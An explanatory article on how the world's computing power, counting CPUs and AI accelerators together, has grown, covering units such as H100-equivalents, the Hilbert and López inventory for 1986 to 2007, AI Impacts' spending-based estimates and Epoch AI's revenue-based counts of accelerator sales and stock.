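# How fast the world's AI computing power grows when CPUs and AI accelerators are counted together

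## What is being added up, and what does growth above 100% a year mean?

Computers do their arithmetic on two broad kinds of processor. A central processing unit (CPU) is a general-purpose chip that runs any program, mostly a few streams of instructions at a time. Every laptop, phone and server has at least one. An AI accelerator is a chip designed or adapted for the arithmetic of neural networks, the layered mathematical models behind present-day AI. The most common accelerators are data-centre versions of the graphics processing unit (GPU), most of them from NVIDIA. Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) and Amazon's Trainium are also accelerators. The world's computing power, or compute, is the amount of arithmetic that all these chips together could do each second. Growth above 100% a year means that this total more than doubles in twelve months.

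Forecasters care about the total because developers have made AI models more capable largely by using more compute, and the research institute Epoch AI argues that the overall buildout of compute would have to speed up for this scaling to continue. There is no agreed data series for CPUs and accelerators together because there is no agreed unit that measures both fairly. Even for AI hardware alone, public data "can be fragmented and incomplete", according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

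### One matrix multiplication, three chips

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is multiplication of matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. A typical layer multiplies a matrix of data from the previous layer by a matrix of weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and passes on the product.

Multiplying a matrix with the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by one with the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8) takes sixteen operations. The top-left number of the product comes from the first row of the first matrix and the first column of the second: 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19. The same method gives the other three numbers, 22, 43 and 50. Each of the four numbers takes two multiplications and, because each result is added to a running total, two additions. NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* gives the general rule that multiplying a matrix of M rows and K columns by one of K rows and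 N columns takes 2 × M × N × K operations. For two square matrices with 8,192 rows each, one of the guide's examples, that is about 1.1 trillion operations.

A CPU works through the job nearly one calculation at a time. Google Cloud's *TPU architecture* explains that the chip repeatedly loads values from memory, calculates and stores the result, and that this can hold up the whole process because memory is slow compared with the calculation. This description is simplified, since modern CPUs have several cores and each core can apply one instruction to a short row of numbers at once, but its main point is correct. The advantage of a CPU is flexibility, since the same chip can run a word processor, a bank's transactions or a neural network.

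The four results do not depend on one another, so a GPU can compute them side by side on four arithmetic units. According to Google Cloud, a modern GPU has 2,500 to 5,000 such units and about a tenfold advantage over a CPU on typical neural-network training. Some chips have many more units. The H100, the NVIDIA accelerator used for comparison in most of what follows, has 16,896 units for 32-bit arithmetic in its larger version, as well as 528 Tensor Cores, which are circuits that only multiply matrices and add up the results (NVIDIA, 2022).

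Google's TPU is even more specialised and cannot run a word processor. Its multiplying units are arranged in a grid, 128 by 128 or 256 by 256 depending on the version, and pass numbers directly to their neighbours, so the chip doesn't have to return to memory partway through a matrix multiplication. The Chip Letter's *Google's First Tensor Processing Unit* works through a two-by-two example on a grid of four units. At each step, numbers move through the grid, and each unit multiplies the pair that reaches it and adds the result to its running total. The bottom-right unit finishes last, at step four. Some units are idle at the start and end, but a new multiplication can enter at the top left before the previous one has finished, so this grid can start a new one every two cycles.

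Which chips count as AI accelerators is partly a matter of choice. Some AI practitioners run neural networks on gaming GPUs, but Epoch AI's *Methodology* leaves these out of its count of AI chips. Accelerators also work alongside CPUs rather than replacing them. NVIDIA's GB200 systems contain one CPU for every two GPUs, and a TPU takes its data from a host computer with its own CPU. A data centre full of accelerators therefore adds to both the CPU and accelerator totals.

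### Rated speed and the H100-equivalent

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is an addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. FLOP/s is the number of these that a chip can do each second. A chip's rated speed is the manufacturer's figure for its maximum FLOP/s, which real work seldom reaches.

A rated speed means little without its number format, or precision, which is how many bits (binary digits) the chip uses to encode each number. Scientific simulation has traditionally used 64. Neural networks can use much coarser numbers, and halving the bits halves the space the data takes up and commonly doubles the speed. NVIDIA's datasheet for the larger H100 gives 34 trillion FLOP/s for ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, or 67 trillion on the Tensor Cores. The Tensor Cores reach about 990 trillion at 16 bits and about 1,980 trillion at 8 bits. (The datasheet prints double these last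 two figures, which applies only when the matrices contain zeros in a regular pattern that the chip can skip. The "dense" figures given here don't require this.) The 8-bit rating is 58 times the ordinary 64-bit one, so at its rated speed one H100 would get through the 1.1 trillion operations above in about half a millisecond with 8-bit numbers and about 32 milliseconds with ordinary 64-bit ones.

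Analysts add up different makes of chip by converting them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), which is the computing power of one NVIDIA H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, divides each chip's peak number of dense 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips sold. Google's seventh-generation TPU can do about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million of these TPUs count as about 2.3 million H100e. The older NVIDIA A100, at 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, counts as about 0.32 H100e.

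Epoch AI notes that the choice of format makes little difference to such ratios among accelerators in most cases, because peak speed usually doubles when the number of bits halves. For example, the A100's ratio to the H100 is also 0.32 at 16 bits. The H100's ratings show that this pattern does not hold between 16 and 64 bits, which matters a good deal once CPUs are included in the total.

### Growth factors and doubling times

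A growth factor is the number a quantity is multiplied by in a year. Growth of 100% is a factor of 2, and growth of 150% is a factor of 2.5, so "growing 2.5×" is not the same as "growing by 250%".

The doubling time follows from the factor. If a quantity grows by the factor g each year, then after t years it stands at g multiplied by itself t times, or gᵗ. Setting gᵗ equal to 2 and solving for t gives ln 2 / ln g years, where ln is the natural logarithm. In months:

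doubling time = 12 × ln 2 / ln(growth factor)

| Growth factor per year | Growth per year | Doubling time | Increase over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.58 | 58% | about 18 months | 10-fold |
| 2.0 | 100% | 12 months | 32-fold |
| 2.3 | 130% | about 10 months | 64-fold |
| 2.5 | 150% | about 9 months | 98-fold |
| 3.3 | 230% | about 7 months | 391-fold |

An eighteen-month doubling is the pace popular accounts give for Moore's law, the long-running trend in the number of components on a chip. The three fastest rates are Epoch AI's figures for accelerators: 2.3 for NVIDIA's chips since 2019, 3.3 for the chips of all the major designers since 2022, and, in *Trends in AI*, 2.5 for the computing power sold each quarter since 2024. These rates cover different chips and different years, so they don't measure the same thing. As the last column shows, growth at 2.5 and growth at 3.3 differ by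 a factor of four after five years.

### New compute and the compute stock

New compute is the computing power of the chips sold in a period. The compute stock is the computing power of all the chips installed and still working at a given date. The two can grow at quite different rates, and a headline about "AI compute" may refer to either. The compute used to train a single model is a third quantity. For frontier models, it has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, by Epoch AI's estimate, partly because developers run more chips in parallel and train for longer.

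Ignoring chips that go out of service, the stock's growth factor for a year is 1 plus the ratio of that year's sales to the stock at the start of the year, both measured in computing power. So the stock grows by more than 100% only when the chips sold that year have more total computing power than all the chips already installed. That is hard to achieve, especially year after year.

When growth in sales slows, growth in the stock slows later and by less. Suppose the industry sells 1 in its first year, then 6, then 15, then 37.5, in arbitrary units. These numbers are invented, but they follow the general pattern of Epoch AI's figures for accelerators, which show roughly sixfold growth in 2023 and about 2.5-fold growth a year since.

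| Year | New compute | Growth in new compute | Stock at year's end | Growth in stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | 1 | – |
| 2 | 6 | 6.0× | 7 | 7.0× |
| 3 | 15 | 2.5× | 22 | 3.1× |
| 4 | 37.5 | 2.5× | 59.5 | 2.7× |

In year 3 sales grow only 2.5-fold, but the stock grows 3.1-fold because the new sales are added to a stock of just 7, built up when sales were small. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth slows to 2.6-fold in year 5 and then gets closer to 2.5-fold without falling below it. Even if sales stayed at 37.5 in year 5, the stock would rise by another 63%. A growth rate measured on the stock soon after a boom therefore overstates how fast chip sales are now growing.

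Chips also wear out, or come to cost more in electricity than they are worth. Epoch AI estimates that an AI chip likely lasts three to six years, but its stock figures are running totals of sales that don't explicitly subtract retired chips. This omission matters little for fast-growing accelerators. If the chips from year 1 of the example had gone out of service by the end of year 4, the stock would be 58.5 instead of 59.5. The omission matters more for the CPUs in a combined count if their computing power grows more slowly, because older chips then make up more of the stock. With nothing retired, chips more than four years old make up under 3% of a stock that grows by a steady factor of 2.5 a year, but 16% of one that grows by a factor of 1.58.

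There is a smaller gap between sale and use. Epoch AI tries to count chips once they are delivered and ready to install, but a data centre may then need more time to bring them online.

### Two meanings of "effective compute"

Some writers use "effective compute" to mean the part of the hardware's rated computing power that real work can use, while others use it to mean the hardware's computing power multiplied by a factor for better algorithms. The two quantities measure different things and need separate names.

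Usable compute here means the part of rated computing power that AI work can draw on after the limits of memory, communication between chips, software and idle time. Memory alone can hold a chip back. NVIDIA's guide gives the example of the V100, an older accelerator that can do about 139 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte of data. Multiplying two square matrices of 8,192 rows involves about 2,730 operations for every byte moved, so the speed of the arithmetic units is the limit. If the second matrix is cut to 128 columns, the figure drops to 124 and the units have to wait for data. Usable compute can also grow at a different rate from rated compute. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity to run AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks over many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year in which rated 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

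Effective compute is reserved for physical compute multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency, which OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has defined as a reduction in the compute needed to train a given capability. Suppose a company owns chips rated at 10,000 H100e and its programs reach 40% of the rated speed. Its usable compute is 4,000 H100e. If its researchers then find a training method that reaches the same performance with half as many operations, its effective compute doubles, although it has not bought a single chip and its usable compute is still 4,000. (NVIDIA has a narrower use of the word again, and labels as "effective" the doubled speeds that depend on skipping zeros.)

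Growth in effective compute is growth in physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. If physical compute grew 2.5-fold a year and algorithms needed half as much compute each year for the same result (a rate assumed for illustration), effective compute would grow fivefold a year, doubling about every five months. A forecaster who mistook that fivefold growth for growth in physical compute, and then added algorithmic progress, would count that progress twice.

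## How fast did the world's computing power grow before the AI boom?

The fullest count of general-purpose and specialised chips together covers 1986 to 2007. It comes from Hilbert and López (2011), *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information*, which estimated how much information the world's devices could store, transmit and process. Hilbert and López (2012), *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute*, revised some of the 2007 figures and explained the choices behind them. The totals imply that computing power grew by about 81% a year over the whole period and by about 95% a year from 2000 to 2007. It was therefore already doubling in little more than a year, mostly because of graphics chips.

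### Counting devices

For each type of device, Hilbert and López multiplied the number in existence by the speed of one device, then added the results. In round numbers, a billion personal computers that each carry out 4 billion instructions per second contribute 4 × 10¹⁸ instructions per second, which is close to their figure for personal computers in 2007. The total is a stock, so it includes older machines at their own slower speeds. It is also a maximum, because it assumes every machine runs at full speed all day.

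The general-purpose group consists of machines whose users decide what to do with them: personal computers, servers and mainframes, supercomputers, games consoles, mobile phones and pocket calculators. Calculators made up 41% of this group's capacity in 1986, according to the 2011 paper. By 2007, personal computers accounted for 66%, games consoles for 25%, servers and mainframes for 3%, and supercomputers for 0.03%.

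The application-specific group consists of chips that do a fixed job inside some other machine. Hilbert and López counted only three prominent kinds, which was enough to show that this group had more capacity than the general-purpose one. Digital signal processors convert between analogue and digital signals in devices such as modems and CD players. Microcontrollers run machines from microwave ovens to cars. The third kind, GPUs, mainly drew images on monitors in this period. Microcontrollers had 90% of the group's capacity in 1986, but by 2007 GPUs had 97% of it and about 94% of the world total, including CPUs.

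"Application-specific" therefore does not mean AI chips. It is also easy to misread as meaning application-specific integrated circuits, which are chips built for one task. Vipul Naik read it that way in research notes from 2014 and concluded that these chips would be of little help with new tasks. But GPUs turned out to be unusually easy to use for other work, including AI.

Hilbert and López counted computing power in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, as measured by a small standard test program called Dhrystone 1.1. An instruction is a single step of a program, such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory. They used MIPS because most of the records for the 1980s and 1990s did, and in the 2011 paper they describe the unit as "imposed upon us by the reality of available statistics". Manufacturers rated GPUs and supercomputers in FLOP/s, so Hilbert and López had to convert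 those ratings to MIPS.

### Growth from 1986 to 2007

The table gives the resulting totals in quadrillions (10¹⁵) of instructions per second. The application-specific figures for 1993 and 2000 are the total minus the general-purpose figure.

| Year | General-purpose | Application-specific | Total | General-purpose share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 41% |
| 1993 | 4.4 | 18 | 22.5 | 20% |
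| 2000 | 290 | 1,510 | 1,800 | 16% |
| 2007 | 6,400 | 190,000 | 196,000 | 3% |

The world's total computing power rose 109-fold from 2000 to 2007. The seventh root of 109 is about 1.95, so it grew by about 95% a year. The other rates for the total are calculated the same way from the table above, using the root that matches the number of years in each period. The rates for the two groups are from Hilbert (2014), *How much of the global information and communication explosion is driven by more ...*

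| Period | General-purpose | Application-specific | Total | Doubling time of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986–1993 | 47% | 70% | 63% | 17 months |
| 1993–2000 | 82% | 87% | 87% | 13 months |
| 2000–2007 | 56% | 101% | 95% | 12.4 months |
| 1986–2007 | 61% | 86% | 81% | 14 months |

Growth in the total never quite passed 100% a year over any of these seven-year periods, though growth in application-specific chips did after 2000. The 2011 paper's often-quoted rates of 58% and 83% are lower than the 61% and 86% here because they measure growth per person, and the world's population was also growing. The paper's abstract gives the 58% rate without labelling it as per person.

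The total sped up partly because application-specific chips, which grew faster, came to make up more of it. If general-purpose machines had grown at a steady 61% a year and application-specific chips at 86%, the total would have grown by about 76% in a year when general-purpose machines made up 41% of it, and by about 85% when they made up 3%. The rest of the acceleration came from the application-specific chips themselves, whose growth rose from 70% to 101% a year. Any sum of a slow-growing series and a fast-growing one, including a sum of CPUs and AI accelerators, speeds up as the faster one becomes a larger share of the total.

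Most of the growth came from faster devices. By Hilbert's figures, the number of application-specific devices rose by 11% a year between 2000 and 2007 and their average speed by 81% a year, so their total computing power roughly doubled each year (1.11 × 1.81 ≈ 2). The number of general-purpose machines rose by 10% a year and their average speed by 42%.

### How far to trust the inventory

The Los Angeles Times' *Calculating the Revolution* cited a finding from the 1993 Computer Industry Almanac that the power of the world's computers, in MIPS, had risen elevenfold in six years. That is about 49% a year, very close to the 47% that Hilbert and López found for general-purpose machines from 1986 to 1993. This is a rough outside check on the early years, but it doesn't cover the later years or GPUs, where most of the capacity was.

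Hilbert and López regarded their computing estimates as less solid than those for storage and communication. Computing power has no accepted unit comparable to the bit for information. MIPS is biased towards some chip designs, and the estimates leave out improvements in software because nobody had statistics on which algorithms the world's machines were running. The totals also undercount application-specific chips, because the sample of them is incomplete.

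The conversion of GPU ratings into MIPS matters most, because nearly all of the 2007 total depends on it. If it made GPUs look ten times more powerful than they were in 2007, correcting it would lower that year's total from 196 × 10¹⁸ to about 31 × 10¹⁸ instructions per second. But growth since 1986 would only fall from 81% a year to 66%, because the error is spread over 21 years. The long-run growth rate is therefore much less sensitive to such an error than the 2007 level is, though a comparison of that level with a later estimate by some other method would still carry the full error.

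The series also stops in 2007. Hilbert's website lists later updates for storage and telecommunications but none for computing, so anyone who wanted a newer total had to extrapolate the old trend or find another method.

### Estimating computing power from spending

The main alternative starts from money. Hilbert and López describe an early version, in which James Short, Roger Bohn and Chaitanya Baru estimated the work done by company servers from what companies had spent on them. For the stock of all hardware, the simplest form is:

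computing power = dollars spent per year × FLOP/s per dollar × years of life

This method requires only a market total, a price and a lifespan, not a list of devices. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, first used it to test someone else's estimate.

That estimate comes from notes Naik compiled for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI. He described the notes as not independently vetted. He guessed that the world's computers were performing between 10²⁰ and 10²² FLOP/s and could perform between 10²² and 10²⁴ if all ran at full capacity, though he thought the energy cost would make that unsustainable.

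Part of the hundredfold gap between Naik's two ranges probably comes from a misreading. He took Hilbert and López's 2007 figure for general-purpose computers as the computing people actually did, but it measured installed capacity. Hilbert and López put the share in use at only 6% to 9%, based on the hours people spent at their machines. If total installed capacity had kept growing at 86% to 95% a year after 2007, it would have reached about 1.5 to 2 × 10²² by 2014. That is at the bottom of Naik's full-capacity range and far below the top.

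AI Impacts' *Global computing capacity* objected that the world could not have paid for 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP/s of hardware. The cheapest source of computing AI Impacts knew of in 2015 was the GPU, at about $3 per billion FLOP/s. If hardware lasts three years, that is $1 per billion FLOP/s per year. Keeping that much capacity in service would then cost $10 trillion to $1,000 trillion a year, or 13% to 1,300% of the world's yearly output of about $80 trillion. Grace (2016), writing for AI Impacts, raised the same puzzle with slightly updated figures, which implied that computing hardware was worth between 40% and 4,000% of all the world's wealth.

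AI Impacts then estimated the world's computing capacity from spending on hardware, which it put at $300 billion to $1,500 billion in 2015. At $3 per billion FLOP/s, that would buy 1 to 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s a year, or 3 to 15 × 10²⁰ over three years. To allow for various errors, AI Impacts reduced the low end to 0.75 × 10²⁰. But this was less than Hilbert and López had found for 2007, and the stock was unlikely to have shrunk, so AI Impacts raised the low end again, for a final range of 2 to 15 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s at the end of 2015.

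### The apparent slowdown after 2007

Compared with the 2007 total, that range implies growth of 0% to 25% a year, down from about 81% a year over the previous two decades. AI Impacts found this slowdown surprising and suggested that hardware prices had stopped falling as fast or that people were spending less, but it did not resolve the question.

A slowdown anywhere near this large is doubtful. The 0% comes from using the 2007 total as the floor for 2015, so it isn't a finding. The comparison also treats an instruction and a floating-point operation as equal, and the page is now marked as out of date and possibly inaccurate even for 2015.

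The price looks like the weakest input. A reader's comment under the AI Impacts page gives the speed of a 2017 Xbox as six trillion FLOP/s. At $3 per billion FLOP/s, the console would have cost $18,000, but it sold for about $500, or roughly eight cents per billion. Two years of falling prices cannot explain a gap that large. The $3 figure may be closer to the price of speed in typical work than to the price of rated speed, but then it should not be compared with totals of rated speeds.

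The objection to Naik is much weaker at the console's price. His lower figure of 10²² FLOP/s would have cost about 0.35% of world output a year, which is affordable. His upper figure would still have cost about 35%, so the objection still applies to that figure.

But putting the lower price into AI Impacts' own calculation gives 1 to 5 × 10²² FLOP/s for 2015, which can't be right either, because it is more than AI Impacts' later estimate for all the world's GPUs in 2023. The calculation assumes that every dollar buys the cheapest arithmetic on the market, but much of the world's hardware budget goes on machines that offer far less arithmetic per dollar. This assumption raises the estimate, while using too high a price lowers it, and the two errors may not cancel.

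The market totals are also unreliable. AI Impacts found two figures for worldwide hardware spending from the same statistics provider, $418 billion for 2012 and $987 billion for 2013. Estimating the stock as three times one year's purchases adds another error, because it assumes that people bought just as much in each of the two years before. If purchases were doubling every year, three years' worth would total only 1.75 times the latest year's. The faster computing power grows, the more this method overstates the stock.

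### The 2023 estimate for GPUs and TPUs

AI Impacts' *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023) uses the method more carefully. For each year, it multiplies the size of the GPU market by the 32-bit FLOP/s that a dollar bought and by the share of that year's GPUs still working. Its central estimate is 3.95 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, assuming that GPUs last six years on average, with lifetimes spread around that average.

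Google's TPUs add about 0.03 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, under 1% of the total. Google had said that its Oklahoma data centre held 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s of TPUs, and AI Impacts extrapolated from this to the seven data centres that appeared to have them. The TPU figure is for a 16-bit format, so strictly it should not be added to the rest, but it is too small for the mismatch to matter much. The combined figure is 3.98 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, with a range from 1.41 × 10²¹ to 7.77 × 10²¹.

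This version no longer assumes that every hardware dollar buys a GPU, or that past purchases matched the latest ones. It leaves out CPUs and still depends on market reports whose full text is behind a paywall, so the scope of those reports isn't entirely clear. They seem to include the graphics circuits built into ordinary consumer devices, such as Apple's. AI Impacts calls the lifespans "highly speculative". In December 2024 the group added a note that the figures probably reflect maximum performance, and that the analysis had not considered typical performance.

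The growth of the combined total between 2007 and the early 2020s is not known. Comparing the 2007 inventory with this estimate gives growth of about 21% a year, or between 13% and 27% across the 2023 range, which would again suggest a long slump after 2007. But if the inventory overstated GPUs tenfold, the same comparison would give about 37% a year. The two figures also differ in what they include and in what they count as an operation.

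### Why the old totals don't join today's series

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI accelerators has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Its series counts only AI chips and leaves out the graphics hardware in homes and offices that makes up most of the 2007 and 2023 totals. Joining either total to the Epoch AI series would therefore show a fall in computing power that never happened.

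There is also no fixed way to convert between the units. Hilbert and López counted instructions, AI Impacts mostly counted 32-bit operations, and an H100-equivalent is a quantity of 8-bit operations. If one instruction counts as one 8-bit operation, all the world's computers in 2007 equaled about 99,000 H100s. If it counts as one ordinary 64-bit operation, they equaled about 5.8 million. An instruction is neither, and many instructions do no arithmetic, so there is no way to tell which figure is closer.

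## How is the stock of AI accelerators estimated, and how fast is it growing?

Makers of AI accelerators rarely publish how many of each model they sell, and no public register lists the chips in service. But most of the big makers and their suppliers are publicly traded and report revenue every quarter. Epoch AI uses that revenue to estimate how many chips were sold, and its AI Chip Sales database is the source of most of the growth rates below. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the accelerators sold up to the end of 2025 had the computing power of roughly 20 million H100s. New compute has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

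### From revenue to computing power

You, Somala and Edelman (2025), in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, describe the method. For NVIDIA and its rival AMD, they take the revenue from AI chips, split it among the chip models on sale, and divide each model's part by its average price. That gives a number of chips, which they convert into H100-equivalents:

computing power in H100e = revenue from the model ÷ price per chip × chip's speed relative to an H100

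AMD's MI300X, which competes with the H100, shows how this works. In the second quarter of 2024, AMD reported $2.83 billion of data-centre revenue, a figure that combines AI chips with server CPUs. Its chief executive, Lisa Su, said that revenue from the MI300 family had passed $1 billion in a quarter for the first time. You and colleagues divided AMD's AI revenue among its models using launch dates, known customers and company remarks. Their entry for the MI300X in that quarter comes to:

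$1,008,762,500 ÷ $12,500 = 80,701 chips

80,701 chips × 1.32 = about 106,600 H100e

The 1.32 is the chip's rated 8-bit speed divided by the H100's. The other inputs are uncertain. For the price, You and colleagues found reports between $10,000 and $15,000, with Microsoft apparently paying about $10,000. They therefore run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws the revenue, the split and the price at random from plausible ranges, works out the number of chips, and repeats this many times. The 80,701 chips are the median result, and 90% of the results lie between about 63,000 and 103,000. Most of that spread comes from the price. With revenue held at $1.009 billion, a price of $15,000 gives 67,000 chips and a price of $10,000 gives 101,000. (The dollar figure in the entry is itself the median number of chips times $12,500, so the division above illustrates the method but cannot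 check it.)

The data for NVIDIA are better because the company reports its revenue from computing hardware separately from networking and comments on how much each generation of chips contributed. Its computing revenue was $11.3 billion in the financial year to January 2023 and $102.3 billion two years later.

NVIDIA has given some totals that can be used to check these estimates. It said that by October 2025 it had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, not counting sales to China, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation. The entries in the January 2026 edition of Epoch AI's database add up to about 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.5 million Blackwell chips, which is 8% above and 15% below NVIDIA's figures. Since a Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100e, matching NVIDIA's figures would add roughly 0.9 million H100e to the world total, or about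 5%. Some of the gap may be due to rounding in NVIDIA's figures.

The revenue figures do not match quite as well. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put Hopper sales at $100 billion, or $25,000 a chip, but You and colleagues get about $126 billion when they split NVIDIA's reported revenue by generation. They suggest the difference may include server parts sold with the chips and sales of the L40, a less powerful chip that they did not count separately.

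### Google, Amazon and Huawei

Google does not disclose how many TPUs it has, so You and colleagues start from the accounts of Broadcom, the chip company that sells them to Google. Broadcom handles the physical design and places the manufacturing orders. It earned $12.2 billion from AI chips in its 2024 financial year, and its managers have said that custom accelerators bring in 65% to 70% of AI chip revenue, which would be $8 billion to $8.5 billion. Meta, the other main customer, spent about $1 billion with Broadcom that year. That leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion for TPUs.

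Google does not publish what it pays for a TPU either. You et al. estimate the price by adding Broadcom's profit to the manufacturing cost, which includes the processor, its memory and the packaging that joins them. At a gross margin of 60%, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = $2,500. They consider margins of 50% to 65% plausible, which would put the price between $2,000 and about $2,860.

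For the seventh-generation TPU, this method gives a price of about $12,000. Outside estimates range from $8,000 to $13,000, and at $8,000 the same spending would buy 50% more chips. This uncertainty hardly affected the total for 2025, when Google was only beginning to receive the chip. It matters more now that TPU shipments are larger and have shifted to more powerful models. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with a total computing power of 2 million H100e, double that of the previous quarter.

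Amazon's Trainium chips are the hardest to count, because Amazon designs them for its own data centres and there is no chip revenue to start from. You and colleagues start with two sites built for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, where they estimate there are about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips, based on satellite data and Amazon's statements. They judge that these sites hold about half of all Trainium2 chips, based on indirect evidence such as the growth in Amazon's income from renting out the chips. Their central estimate is 2.5 million by the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 2 million to 3 million.

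Epoch AI has the least confidence in this part of the database, and the figures have already changed considerably. The January 2026 edition gave Amazon about 388,000 H100e for the last quarter of 2025. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, which uses the same unit and has complete data for that quarter, gives 221,000.

For Huawei's Ascend chips, You and colleagues combine other analysts' published estimates, which disagree widely. For 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000 chips, while the US Commerce Department gave 200,000, possibly because it counted only chips made entirely in China. You and colleagues chose 800,000, or about 530,000 H100e, mainly because SemiAnalysis had published much more detail.

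The weak estimates for Trainium2 and Huawei chips have little effect on the world total. The difference between 2 million and 3 million Trainium2 chips is about 0.7 million H100e, or 3% of the world total of 20 million H100e. Replacing the Huawei figure for 2025 with the Commerce Department's would lower the total by about 2%. Errors in the prices of NVIDIA and Google chips affect the total far more because, according to Voronoi, NVIDIA supplied 65.5% of the computing power sold in the last quarter of 2025 and Google about 22%.

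### Why the published growth rates differ

Epoch AI has published several growth rates for accelerators in less than two years, for different chips, periods and quantities.

| Published | Chips covered | Quantity | Period | Growth factor per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | NVIDIA | Stock | Since 2019 | 2.3 | About 10 months |
| January 2026 | Major designers | New compute | Since 2022 | 3.3 (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1) | 7 months (6 to 8) |
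| October 2026 | Major designers | New compute | Since 2024 | 2.5 | 9 months |
| November 2026 | Major designers | Stock | Mid-2025 to mid-2026 | 2.6 | About 9 months |

The growth figure of 2.3 averages the recent boom with slower years before it. Even in 2022, NVIDIA's sales rose only from about 71,000 H100e in the second quarter to 77,000 in the fourth. The boom came with the H100, and Epoch AI estimates that in early 2025 that chip's generation, Hopper, made up 77% of the computing power of all NVIDIA's AI chips.

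The growth rate of 3.3 is high because its period includes the sixfold jump of 2023, which followed the release of ChatGPT. Epoch AI got this single rate by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of quarterly sales. The fit assumes a constant growth rate, so 3.3 is too low for 2023 and too high for the years since. The interval of 2.7 to 4.1 reflects how closely the quarterly figures follow the line. It does not account for changes in the growth rate or for a price that is wrong in every quarter.

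Epoch AI's page on the January 2026 finding also describes it as growth in "total available computing capacity", although the line was fitted to sales. Sales and the stock have grown at different rates because growth has not been steady. The page still shows the 3.3-fold rate, which continues to circulate. The 2.5-fold rate is a better measure of current growth in new compute because it leaves out the 2023 jump.

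The slowdown also appears in the yearly totals below, which add up the entries in the January 2026 edition of the database, with Voronoi's figures for the last quarter of 2025.

| Year | New compute (million H100e) | Growth in new compute | Stock at year's end (million H100e) | Growth in stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.28 | – | 0.28 | – |
| 2023 | 1.3 | 4.6× | 1.6 | 5.6× |
| 2024 | 5.3 | 4.1× | 6.9 | 4.4× |
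| 2025 | 14 | 2.7× | 21 | 3.1× |

The last row agrees with Epoch AI's own summary, in which new compute grew 2.7-fold in 2025 and the stock tripled. The figure for stock growth in 2023 is too high because the database doesn't include chips sold before 2022.

The growth of 4.1 in 2024 is higher than the quarterly rate of about 2.5 partly because sales climbed steeply during 2023. They rose from about 0.12 million H100e in the first quarter to 0.53 million in the fourth, so 2024 began far above the 2023 average. Yearly totals therefore show a slowdown later than quarterly figures do.

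Part of the increase also comes from a change in coverage. The database includes AMD, Amazon and Huawei only from 2024, so their chips enter that year's total all at once. New compute from NVIDIA and Google alone grew 3.1-fold.

Epoch AI expects the missing data to have a minimal effect on its 3.3-fold rate, and says the three companies accounted for less than 10% of chip production in early 2024. But in its data, they account for about 25% of the computing power sold in that quarter. Leaving them out for the whole period makes a line fitted to the same data grow about a tenth more slowly. That would lower the 3.3-fold rate to about 3, a modest correction that stays within the interval. The 2.5-fold rate is unaffected because data for all five companies go back to the start of 2024.

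Epoch AI finds some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. NVIDIA has begun shipping its next generation, Rubin, but had recognised no revenue from it by the end of its financial quarter in July 2026.

The November 2026 finding may also indicate slower growth. If the stock grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, chips sold in that year added 1.6 times the stock at its start. By the January edition's figures, that is about 20 million H100e, up from about 9 million the year before, so annual sales grew about 2.2-fold. This calculation combines two editions of a database that Epoch AI keeps revising, so the difference between 2.2 and 2.5 deserves little weight. It also excludes the doubling of TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026, which came after the period it covers.

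### How large the stock is

When Epoch AI launched the database in January 2026, it put the total at more than 15 million H100e. Adding the rest of 2025 raised the figure to about 20 million. The most recent growth estimate, reported by the Russian technology site iXBT in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), covers the year from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. The entries up to mid-2025 sum to about 12.6 million H100e, so 2.6-fold growth implies about 33 million by mid-2026. By then, the Blackwell generation made up half of the stock's rated computing power.

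AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about the near future of AI, estimated the world's stock in 2025 at 10 million H100e. Epoch AI's entries reach 9.6 million at the end of March 2025. The two figures are close, which suggests that the rough size is right, though both may well draw on some of the same analysts and company reports.

The total of 33 million has no published uncertainty interval. Epoch AI gives intervals for individual chips and quarters, and most of them extend about 1.5-fold in either direction from the median. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel in a sum of more than a hundred entries, and the total would be more certain than any one entry. But a wrong assumption about the price of an H100 would affect every quarter in which NVIDIA sold it. Such mistakes affect the growth rate less than the total, because an error of the same percentage at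 the start and end of a period cancels out.

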